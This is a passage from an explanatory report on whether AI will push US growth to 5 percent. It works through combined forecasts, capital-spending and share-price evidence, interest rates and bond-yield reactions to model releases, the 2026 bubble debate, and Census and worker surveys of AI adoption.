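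Forecasts of AI progress also change quickly, in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to 15 percent. In 2026, several new models exceeded the expectations described in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes software forecasts made in January 2026 as "much too conservative" a month later. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in a large survey for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken one year before. A forecast of AI progress from early 2025 is therefore out of date, and the main growth survey, which closed in February 2026, is starting to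 go out of date too.

These forecasts don't show which group to trust on growth. The economists' forecasts concern 2030 and later, so nobody can score them yet. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending current trends. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions also had almost no correlation with their views about long-run risks.

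### Combining the forecasts

Averaging works because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out. Weitz's *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (2026) reports that company finance chiefs disagree about GDP growth three times as much as professional forecasters do, but their average forecast is just as accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the probabilities in about a million crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

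Averaging forecasts does not remove an error they all share, such as one that comes from relying on the same chart of past growth. Adding many poor forecasts does not help either. In a 2026 contest, a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs came within 0.26 points per question of ten professional forecasters, whereas a team of all 274 programs finished 12 points behind (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). For the running question, the nine institutional projections should count as one forecast, because they use similar methods and nearly all give the same answer.

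The first step is to convert each forecast into an answer to the same question, such as how likely growth is to reach 5 percent two years in a row within the next five years. Suppose that yearly growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so that about two-thirds of years fall within 1.75 points of the trend. With a trend of 2.5 percent, growth reaches 5 percent in 7.7 percent of years, which matches the frequency since 1974. The chance of two such years in a row within five years is 2 percent if the trend is 2.5 percent, 13 percent if it is 3.5 percent, and 41 percent if it is 4.5 percent.

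The survey ranges show how unsure each group is about average growth. Part of that uncertainty comes from ordinary year-to-year variation, which the calculation behind the next table removes before averaging the chance over the possible growth trends. The calculation also assumes that respondents would give ranges for 2027–31 similar to those they gave for 2025–29.

| Forecast | Median growth | 80 percent range | Implied chance of a yes |
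|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional projections | 2.0% | None given | 1% |
| Economists, main survey | 2.5% | 1.0–4.0% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, main survey | 2.5% | 1.0–4.0% | 6% |
| AI experts, main survey | 2.5% | 1.2–4.4% | 8% |
| Superforecasters, LEAP | 2.5% | 1.0–4.4% | 8% |
| Economists, LEAP | 2.5% | 0.6–5.0% | 13% |
| AI experts, LEAP | 2.5% | 0.5–5.1% | 14% |

All six survey groups have the same median, but the implied chances of a yes run from 6 to 14 percent, almost entirely because the upper ends of their ranges differ. By the same method, the economists' range for the rapid scenario implies a 23 percent chance of a yes if that scenario happens.

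Averaging the two surveys for each group gives about 9.5 percent for economists, 7 percent for superforecasters and 11 percent for AI experts. Averaging these three figures with the institutional projections gives about 7 percent.

Company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so I assume 50 percent for them. I give this figure a quarter of the weight of the other forecasts because the leaders have a stake in the answer. Including it at that weight raises the average to about 10 percent, while full weight would raise it to 16 percent. The choice of weight is a judgment, and it affects the result more than any other step.

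The average should be a mean, because a median can hide a minority view. If four forecasters say 1 percent and a fifth says 30 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is 6.8 percent. However, one careless answer can dominate the mean.

The 10 percent figure is probably too high, because some respondents seem to have set their ranges carelessly. LEAP's median economist gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would average 5 percent or more over 2025–29. But growth in 2025 was only about 2 percent, so the other four years would have to average about 5.7 percent. Few economists would give that a one-in-ten chance if asked directly. The respondents also knew the historical record, so their forecasts are not independent of the 4 percent starting probability, and it would be a mistake to multiply the two as separate evidence. Giving the 4 and 10 percent figures equal weight produces 7 percent.

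I update the probabilities for the four bands of average growth in the same way. The range from the main survey's economists implies about 40 percent for little effect, 27 percent for an ordinary gain and 33 percent for a large one. Averaging these with the starting probabilities gives about 32, 44 and 23.5 percent. I leave explosive growth at 0.5 percent, because an 80 percent range gives almost no information about outcomes that extreme.

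## Reading share prices, interest rates and investment

Investors and companies make forecasts too, and they lose money when they are wrong. Share prices, interest rates and spending on data centers all depend partly on what people expect from AI. But investors can't buy shares in US GDP itself, so a reader has to consider what else could explain the same prices and spending.

### What a share price measures

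A share gives its owner part of one company's future profits. High AI share prices therefore show, at most, that investors expect certain companies to earn a lot. Those profits could come from fast growth in the market for AI, but they could also come from taking sales from rivals. If a bank replaces $30 million of ordinary software with $30 million of AI services that do the same job, the AI company's shares may rise and the software company's may fall, while the economy produces the same as before. Investors may also be wrong, as they were about optical networking in 1999.

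Looking at the whole stock market removes part of the problem, because gains that one listed company makes at another's expense cancel out. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, do this with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In May 2026 its dividend yield, or dividends as a share of price, was 1.06 percent. Shareholders' return is roughly the dividend yield plus the growth rate of dividends. If they require about 8 percent a year after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year, far faster than the economy has ever grown for long.

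The 8 percent return is an assumption, however. Investors who would accept 6 percent need to expect growth of only 5 percent. Counting the cash that companies return by buying back their own shares lowers the implied growth further. Some of the growth could come from sales abroad or from paying less in wages, neither of which requires the US economy to speed up.

### How much revenue would repay the spending

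Five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) do most of the building. The table gives Wachter and Wachter's figures for the companies' capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
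| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

These are worldwide totals and include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, because none of the companies had published a forecast for that year. The investment firm AllianceBernstein, writing for Advisor Perspectives, projects nearly $1.6 trillion for 2030. It also found that companies had raised their spending plans by 131 percent in the year to May 2026.

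Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, puts AI revenue at just under $300 billion and says the industry needs $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its plans, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026).

Cash is also getting tighter. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reports in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) that the largest American technology companies spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations for the first time in the third quarter of 2025. Morgan Stanley expects nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure spending worldwide through 2028, with about half needing outside financing (Fortune, 2026). AllianceBernstein thinks the five companies' own cash may fall short after 2027.

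A short calculation shows where a figure like Bernstein's could come from. Suppose that investors require a return of 15 percent a year and that equipment loses 25 percent of its remaining value each year, the figures Wachter and Wachter use. The assets bought in 2026 must then earn, in their first year and after running costs:

$755 billion × (0.15 + 0.25) = $302 billion

If electricity, staff and other running costs take half of revenue, the companies need about $604 billion of revenue that year from the 2026 purchases alone. The required revenue falls by a quarter each year as the equipment ages, to $453 billion in the second year and $340 billion in the third. The total over the equipment's life is about $2.4 trillion.

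The companies are still buying equipment. If they spent $755 billion every year, their equipment would eventually be worth $755 billion / 0.25, or about $3 trillion. To earn 40 percent a year on that, they would need $1.2 trillion a year after running costs, or about $2.4 trillion of revenue. That is within Bernstein's range and about eight times what he says the industry earns now.

The required first-year revenue is sensitive to the assumptions. With a 10 percent return and 15 percent depreciation, it drops from $604 billion to about $380 billion. If instead running costs took only a quarter of revenue, it would be about $400 billion. The comparison with AI revenue is also a little unfair to the companies, since better AI can raise Google's or Meta's advertising income without being recorded as AI revenue.

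Some AI revenue comes from the industry's own money. A chip or cloud company invests in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on chips or cloud services. *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts this circular financing at over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt.

Revenue of $2.4 trillion would be a great success for the companies, but it is only about 2 percent of world output. If American customers supplied half of it, and each dollar they spent added a dollar to US output over five years, US growth would be about 0.8 percentage points a year higher. For growth to be 3 points higher, each dollar spent would have to add nearly four dollars to output. So the investment could pay off even if the answer to the running question is no.

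### What the spending implies if companies are right

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify this spending. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar earns only the required return. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning then rises in proportion to the AI sector's productivity.

If the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced the quarter of the equipment that wore out, the companies owned $620 billion of equipment before the boom. They are on course to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. If the stock has to grow to *m* times its old size, then:

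2,452 / 620 = 0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*

The first term is the cost of replacing a year's wear on the old equipment, the second is the cost of the additional equipment, and the third is the cost of replacing wear on the larger stock for three more years. Solving for *m* gives 2.69, so productivity in the AI sector must have risen about 2.7-fold. The sector made up about 3 percent of output before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5 percent to GDP.

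Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year, 2024–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points |

Only the table's moderate scenario comes from the investment data. The other two depend on a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in each of two years, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents maximum uncertainty. The 75 percent chance that AI adds at least 2.8 points a year therefore follows from that assumption and is not a finding. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, treats the moderate scenario as the most useful one for decisions. With 2 percent growth from other sources, that scenario gives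 growth of about 2.8 percent, which is still in the band for an ordinary gain.

Even the moderate scenario depends on the estimate for 2027, which accounts for 44 percent of the total spending. If the companies only repeated their 2026 spending in 2027, the 2.7-fold rise would become 2.4-fold. The model also has the AI sector's output rising from $870 billion to about $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027, an increase equal to about five times the AI revenue Bernstein counts. The model's sector is broader than AI sales, but most of the increase would still have to come from customers who are not yet paying.

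The method's most serious weakness is that it assumes companies' expectations are correct, so it cannot test whether they are inflated. Applied to the fiber companies of the late 1990s, it would have found a huge rise in the value of carrying internet traffic, because those companies expected one. Wachter and Wachter say that the spending may reflect a bubble, and that if the boom never arrives, it will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

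### Racing and fear of missing out

A company can also have good reasons to overspend. Suppose five companies compete for a market in which the leader will take nearly everything, and each believes it has a 40 percent chance of winning. Their estimates add up to 200 percent, so together they will invest as if the market were twice its real size. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showing that such races produce too much investment in total, even when each company acts sensibly on its own.

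Wachter and Wachter check this by repeating their calculation for each company as if it alone would survive. The required rise in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so every company still seems to expect a large increase. But if several fail, much of the equipment is lost too and the gain to GDP shrinks.

Fear of missing out has a similar effect. If chatbots threaten Google's search business, Google may spend heavily to protect its existing profits, which can be a good decision for its shareholders even if AI adds nothing to its income. Krugman suggests that the boom may instead be "a tech-bro midlife crisis," with billionaires trying to repeat their early success.

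Investment can also understate what AI can do. A company with little competition might build less than it could sell, and cautious managers might wait too long. Outsiders cannot tell from total spending whether this underinvestment outweighs overinvestment, though overinvestment seems more likely when five companies are building for the same customers.

### Why interest rates should rise before a transformation

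Interest rates avoid one of the problems with share prices, because a government bond pays the same amount whichever companies succeed. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise well before transformative AI arrives if investors see it coming. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. People who expect AI to cause human extinction also have little reason to save, so that expectation should raise rates too.

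A simple textbook version of the argument is:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction − an allowance for uncertainty

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. Suppose γ is 1 and investors become sure that growth will rise from 2 to 7 percent in ten years' time. Average growth over the next 30 years would then be 5.3 percent, so the 30-year real rate should rise by about 3.3 percentage points.

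In May 2026 the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was 2.7 percent. If AI had already added 3.3 points to that yield, it would be about -0.6 percent without AI, and it has rarely been below zero. In their original post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

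The argument is a good reply to someone who says investors are sure of a transformation, but it is much weaker against someone who gives one a 10 percent chance. In the example above, a 10 percent chance would raise the 30-year rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, which ordinary changes in inflation or government borrowing would hide. Interest rates therefore can't help a forecaster choose between 2 and 10 percent for the running question.

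Economists also dispute the theory because uncertainty makes people save more, which pushes rates down. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth reaches about 7 percent a year, but safe rates rise by only about half a percentage point. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe rate falls to near zero.

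Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. Saving would look pointless if growth brought more of what people already buy, but people might save hard to afford entirely new goods, such as a treatment that added 20 healthy years.

High interest rates are as hard to interpret as low ones. In October 2026, ten-year government bond yields in the United States, Germany and Japan were at their highest in years. AllianceBernstein had argued in June that high long-term yields reflected hopes of faster growth from AI. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, attributed them to risks such as disrupted trade and expensive energy, according to CFi.CN's *IMF警告AI投资泡沫风险 呼吁全球合作稳增长* (2026).

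### What bond yields did when new models came out

Studying market changes around AI news avoids some of these difficulties, because slow-moving causes such as government debt barely change in a few weeks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, measuring US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after.

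Yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell. The simple theory predicts that yields will rise if new models make investors expect a richer future.

To check for coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi compared their results with those from 5,000 sets of random dates. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce a change as extreme as the real one about 4 percent of the time with a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release. With the 30-day window, the figure is 13 percent, so the evidence for the longer window is weak.

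The pattern is clearer when the releases are divided into good and bad news about the pace of progress. Andrews and Farboodi did this using Metaculus, a site where people forecast when general AI will arrive. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases (good news) and later around the time of 13 (bad news). The declines were concentrated around the good-news releases, and this result held at both window lengths in the test with random dates. It also held when any single release was removed, but removing some combinations of two or three made it statistically insignificant. Neither the shares of the chip maker Nvidia nor the S&P 500 showed a lasting reaction to either kind of release.

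In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption or think extreme outcomes are less likely. That reading implies that each release cut expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or nearly 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Few people would believe that good AI news had such an effect, so economists have proposed other explanations:

- **Unequal gains.** In Maresca's model, shareholders capture the gains from AI. Other people, who hold safer assets and depend on wages, expect to be worse off and buy more bonds.
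- **More saving by the rich.** Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, argues that an AI boom makes wealthy households richer. They save much of the gain, which pushes rates down.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. On this account yields fall because investors expect AI to help.

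Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against the safer-debt explanation. The price of insurance against a US government default mostly did not change around the releases, although it should have fallen if investors thought the debt had become safer. Their data cannot distinguish among the other explanations.

The finding also depends on which models are included. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied the releases of 24 closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them, and 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the typical closed release and rose by roughly ten around the typical open one. Across all 47 releases, the effect was about zero.

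Both kinds of model use similar technology, so Björkegren thinks that investors may care about who will profit from AI or how it will spread. For example, open models might lead more companies to borrow and build their own systems, which would raise interest rates. The contrast between the two kinds could also come from other news around the release dates. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's most striking result.

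Bond yields offer some evidence that investors think AI matters beyond the companies that sell it, but no evidence that they expect faster growth. The fall in yields would fit either a boom that makes government debt safer or a future in which most workers get poorer.

### The bubble debate of 2026

In this debate, a bubble means that investors are paying more than they can reasonably expect to get back. In a conversation recorded in November 2026, Bernstein called AI "probably a bubble" because spending far exceeds plausible earnings. He has become more worried as companies have started to borrow. But he thinks AI is likely to raise productivity significantly, and perhaps transform it.

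Furman would not be surprised by a bubble but distrusts his own judgment after his mistake about Tesla. He keeps his savings in a global stock fund, which he describes as an implicit bet that there is no bubble.

Krugman said in the same conversation that he was surprisingly unsure. He had noticed that ordinary people do not seem obsessed with AI shares the way they were with internet shares in the late 1990s. Two weeks earlier he had sounded more certain, predicting in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (Krugman, 2026) that companies would postpone or cancel many of their announced projects. Lenders were getting nervous, and insurance against default by companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had become much more expensive. Local governments were also refusing permits for data centers. Krugman thought a slowdown would be good for the economy, because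 the bubble might then deflate instead of bursting.

Central bankers have mostly warned about borrowing. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, rated the risks to the wider economy as moderate but noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. In Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, Columbia finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh describes how the largest companies have moved from paying for data centers themselves to relying on landlords, private lenders and specially created companies that hold the debt.

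The gap between share and debt prices can exist without either group of investors being wrong. In the earlier example, a company has a 5 percent chance of becoming worth $20 trillion. That chance makes its shares valuable, but a lender gets back only the loan and the interest, however well the company does. Lenders therefore care mostly about the chance of failure, so they can be worried about a company whose shareholders are hopeful.

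The IMF sounds more alarmed. Georgieva said in November that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg." In October the IMF had estimated that a sharp loss of faith in AI would leave world GDP 1.1 percent lower by 2028 and US output 1.8 percent lower, as CFi.CN's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026) reports. US Treasury officials called the IMF too pessimistic and pointed to record share prices. Record prices are a poor answer to the IMF's concern, because prices are also high in a bubble.

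### Bubble or not, transformation or not

Whether AI is a bubble and whether it will transform the economy are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | AI transforms the economy | AI does not transform the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Bubble** | Many AI investors lose money, but other companies gain from cheap and powerful AI | Investors lose money and growth stays near 2 percent, perhaps after a recession |
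| **No bubble** | AI companies earn huge profits and the whole economy speeds up | AI companies earn enough to repay investors, and growth stays in its usual range |

People often discuss only two of these, success on both counts and failure on both. On Bernstein's view, AI could be a bubble and still transform the economy. The guest in an interview that The Ringer (2026) published in March took a similar view, calling AI unquestionably a bubble but comparing it with the railroads, which changed the American economy after ruining many of their investors.

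The least discussed possibility is that AI shares are not in a bubble and AI does not transform the economy either. The revenue calculation shows that this is quite possible, since AI companies could earn $2.4 trillion a year from customers around the world while US growth rose by less than a percentage point.

A burst bubble would probably make a yes on the running question less likely, even if AI eventually transformed the economy. Companies that lost their financing in 2027 or 2028 would build fewer data centers and train fewer large models before the deadline at the end of 2031. An economic rebound would not help much. If US output fell 1.8 percent below its normal path, as in the IMF's estimate, and recovered over two years, growth in each year would be only about 0.9 percentage points above normal, or about 3 percent.

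Some of the equipment would remain usable after its owners failed, and cheap computing power could help other companies adopt AI sooner. But AI equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year has lost about two-thirds of its value after four years, while railway lines stayed useful for decades after the companies that built them failed.

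## Reading adoption figures

Adoption figures describe what firms and workers already do with AI, so they are closer to the conditions for a yes on the running question than investors' spending, which shows what investors expect from it. Published rates for 2026 range from about 25 to nearly 90 percent, and they can all be accurate because they measure different things.

### The ladder of adoption

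An adoption rate is the share of firms or people who report using AI at all in a given period. Intensity of use is how much of their work adopters do with AI. The table shows both for an imaginary insurer with 1,000 employees, starting with the loosest measure.

| Rung | What it counts | The insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | Whether anyone has used AI for the firm | Yes |
| Share of workers | Employees who use it in a given week | 400, or 40% |
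| Share of hours | Working time spent with AI | 2,400 of 40,000 hours a week, or 6% |
| Share of spending | The AI bill compared with payroll | $20,000 of $7 million a month, or 0.3% |
| Redesigned work | Processes the firm has rebuilt around AI | None |

A survey of firms would count this insurer as one adopter, just as it would count a company where AI settled every claim. Some measures are even looser. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, a study of 4.6 million firms, counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, even if it canceled after a month.

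Economy-wide change depends on the deeper levels of adoption. Hulten's theorem estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the cost share of the affected tasks by the saving on them, and an adoption rate gives neither number. The share of work hours spent using AI comes closest to the cost share. Spending shows that firms find AI worth paying for, although falling prices can hide growth in use. Redesigning work probably matters most in the long run, since factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their plants.

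The share of people who use AI at all still limits how much total time people can save by using it. That share can also be an early sign of deeper use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that workers who use AI for one task are more likely to take it up for others, as if learning to use it took a one-time effort.

### The Census Bureau's survey

The standard estimate of AI use among American firms comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which added questions about AI in September 2023. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Bureau samples about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees and divides them into six panels. The Bureau surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business receives the survey once every 12 weeks for a year. In the winter of 2025–26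 only about 10 percent responded. Those 117,000 businesses are enough to keep random error small, but nobody knows whether the other 90 percent use AI more or less than those that responded.

The latest rate is 25.0 percent, for the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census figures by the health care consultancy Kent Applied. A year earlier it was 17.3 percent.

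Every firm has the same weight in this rate, whether it employs two people or 200,000. Allen (2026) points out in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 57 percent of firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9 percent of the total but employ 56 percent of workers.

Large firms use AI more than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to early October for each size of firm. Adoption averaged 40.7 percent among firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5 percent among those with 100 to 249, 27.9 percent among those with 50 to 99, and between 21 and 24 percent in each smaller group.

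The differences between sectors are larger. In the survey that closed on May 3, 39.7 percent of information firms and 33.9 percent of finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers and 19.8 percent of firms nationally, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rates in information and finance showed no statistically significant change since December, but the information sector has relatively few firms, so its rate could move by a few points without the change being significant.

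### How the Census question changed

The Census Bureau has asked about AI in three different ways, and people have misread the results at each stage.

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, based on the Census figures, in which AI use by firms with 250 or more employees fell from about 14 percent in July to about 12 percent in August. A post on Voronoi, a data graphics site, suggested that large companies might be starting to "touch the brakes." Firms that size supply only about 2 percent of the answers, or roughly 440 in a typical survey at the end of 2025, so a single survey has a margin of error of about 3 points. Apollo averaged six surveys, which cuts the margin to a little over 1 point, so chance does not easily explain the whole drop.

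The wording of the question is a better reason for caution. The Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services." A bank whose staff drafted contracts and emails with a chatbot could honestly answer no. Workers reported no decline in use. In Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a quarterly series, the share of employed adults who used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their jobs rose from 35.1 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 40.7 percent in the fourth.

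On November 17, 2025, the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI use "in any of its business functions." *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) recounts that the national rate jumped from about 10 percent to about 18 percent. The jump came from the new wording, not from any change at the firms, but it does show where firms were using AI. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 5 percent to 12 percent in manufacturing and from about 23 percent to 33 percent in professional services. So most of the manufacturers that used AI were using it in their offices rather than to make anything.

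Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* cites a Census economist as saying that broadening the survey question meant starting over and losing the ability to track growth from 2023 to 2025. It also means nobody can tell whether the dip in Apollo's chart was the start of a longer decline. Under the broader question, Willison's average for the largest firms rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

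The Bureau last changed its question on October 19, after a September 2026 executive order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's term for AI. It now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)." It also replaced examples such as machine learning and voice recognition with ones such as generative SI for marketing or coding. The strange name might lead some firms to answer no, while the more familiar examples might lead others to answer yes.

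The first result under the new wording was 24.2 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for the last result under the old wording. But the two figures come from different panels. Kent Applied's compilation has the figures for a fairer test, which compares each panel's answers with its own answers from 12 weeks earlier.

| Two weeks ending | Wording | Rate | Same panel, 12 weeks before | Rise in points |
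|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 23 | AI | 23.2% | 20.6% | 2.6 |
| September 6 | AI | 23.8% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| September 20 | AI | 23.8% | 21.7% | 2.1 |
| October 4 | AI | 24.6% | 21.5% | 3.1 |
| October 18 | Super Intelligence | 24.2% | 21.8% | 2.4 |
| November 1 | Super Intelligence | 25.0% | 22.4% | 2.6 |

The average rise was 2.75 points in the last four surveys with the old wording and 2.5 points in the first two with the new wording. With about 20,000 answers to each survey, random error alone can move such a comparison by almost a point. The new wording seems to have made little difference so far, and the rest of the panels will have seen it by early 2027.

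### Why executives report 69 percent

The best-known higher figure, 69 percent of firms using AI, comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a survey, conducted with central banks, of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours, or less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. That average covers only the executives' own use, not their staff's.

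About nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and a similar share reported no effect on employment. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average, while American executives expected 2.25 percent. The American figure is about 0.75 percentage points a year, a quarter of the 3 points needed for a yes on the running question. Even that probably overstates the effect on GDP, because executives across the four countries expected output to rise by only 0.8 percent, with the rest of the productivity gain coming from employing fewer people.

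The Census rate for the same winter was 18 percent. Allen thinks the gap between the two kinds of survey comes mostly from whom they sample. The Census Bureau counts firms, most of which are tiny. The Atlanta Fed, which runs the American part of the executive survey, weights each firm by its number of employees, and by that measure 78 percent of American workers were at firms that used AI.

When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, the adoption rate rose from 18 to 32 percent. That closes 14 points of a 60-point gap, so most of the difference must come from something else.

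Adoption figures depend partly on what respondents count as use. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks at 23 percent of firms, or 41 percent when weighted by employment. Both figures exceed the shares of firms that reported using AI in a business function, so some companies answered no even though their staff were using it. The Census question also covers only the previous two weeks, and about one respondent in ten does not know the answer. Allen adds that business leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency.

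The executive surveys agree that most of their respondents' firms use AI. In May 2026, two-thirds of 313 Texas executives said their firms used it, according to the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026). The consulting firm McKinsey found nearly nine in ten among 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, more than a third of whom worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) sets this figure beside the others. The Texas rate had not changed since December, while the Census rate rose by about 2 points over the same months. A measure that already counts most firms as users has little room to rise, even if those firms are using AI more.

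The Census figure is the best available estimate of the share of businesses that use AI. The executive surveys give a reasonable upper bound on how many people work somewhere that uses it, but neither source measures how much work AI does.

### What workers report

Surveys of workers get closer to that. Bick and colleagues found that 45.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. The polling company Gallup put the share using any AI at work at 52 percent, but Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that only 15 percent used it every day. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three surveys, two of which show use at work rising toward 50 percent and one of which shows it falling.

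Bick and colleagues get about 5,000 responses a quarter from a commercial panel of people who are paid to take online surveys and who may be unusually comfortable with new software. Their results for ChatGPT use closely match those of a survey that recruits by mailing address and includes people without internet access.

The researchers describe adoption as "widespread but shallow." Each worker sees the ten most important tasks for their occupation and marks which ones they do and which they do with AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70 percent in only one occupation in six and in no single task. Use is highest in management, business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and manual work. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that at least half of workers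 use AI for fewer than 3 percent of job tasks.

Many people therefore do the same tasks without AI that their colleagues do with it. AI's capabilities cannot explain that difference. Adoption could grow a lot if the non-users copied their colleagues, but the gap also shows how long a useful tool can go unused.

The survey also gives reason for caution about forecasts built on "exposure scores," which are researchers' predictions of the tasks AI could affect. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity, including Acemoglu's, usually start from a count of exposed tasks. But the scores explain only between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on which score is used. Clerical workers, for example, use AI much less than their scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

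### From adoption to time saved

The middle rungs of the ladder become more useful when multiplied together. Suppose that half of all workers use AI, that they use it for 6 percent of their hours, and that it saves them 30 percent of the time on that work:

0.50 × 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.009, or 0.9 percent of all working time

An adoption rate of 50 percent can thus go with a saving of less than one hour in a hundred.

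Each of these inputs has been measured. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, and that AI assisted 6.3 percent of work hours. The 6.3 percent can't replace the 6 percent in the example because it is a share of all workers' hours, with non-users counted as zero. Among users, the share is 6.3 / 39.2, or about 16 percent.

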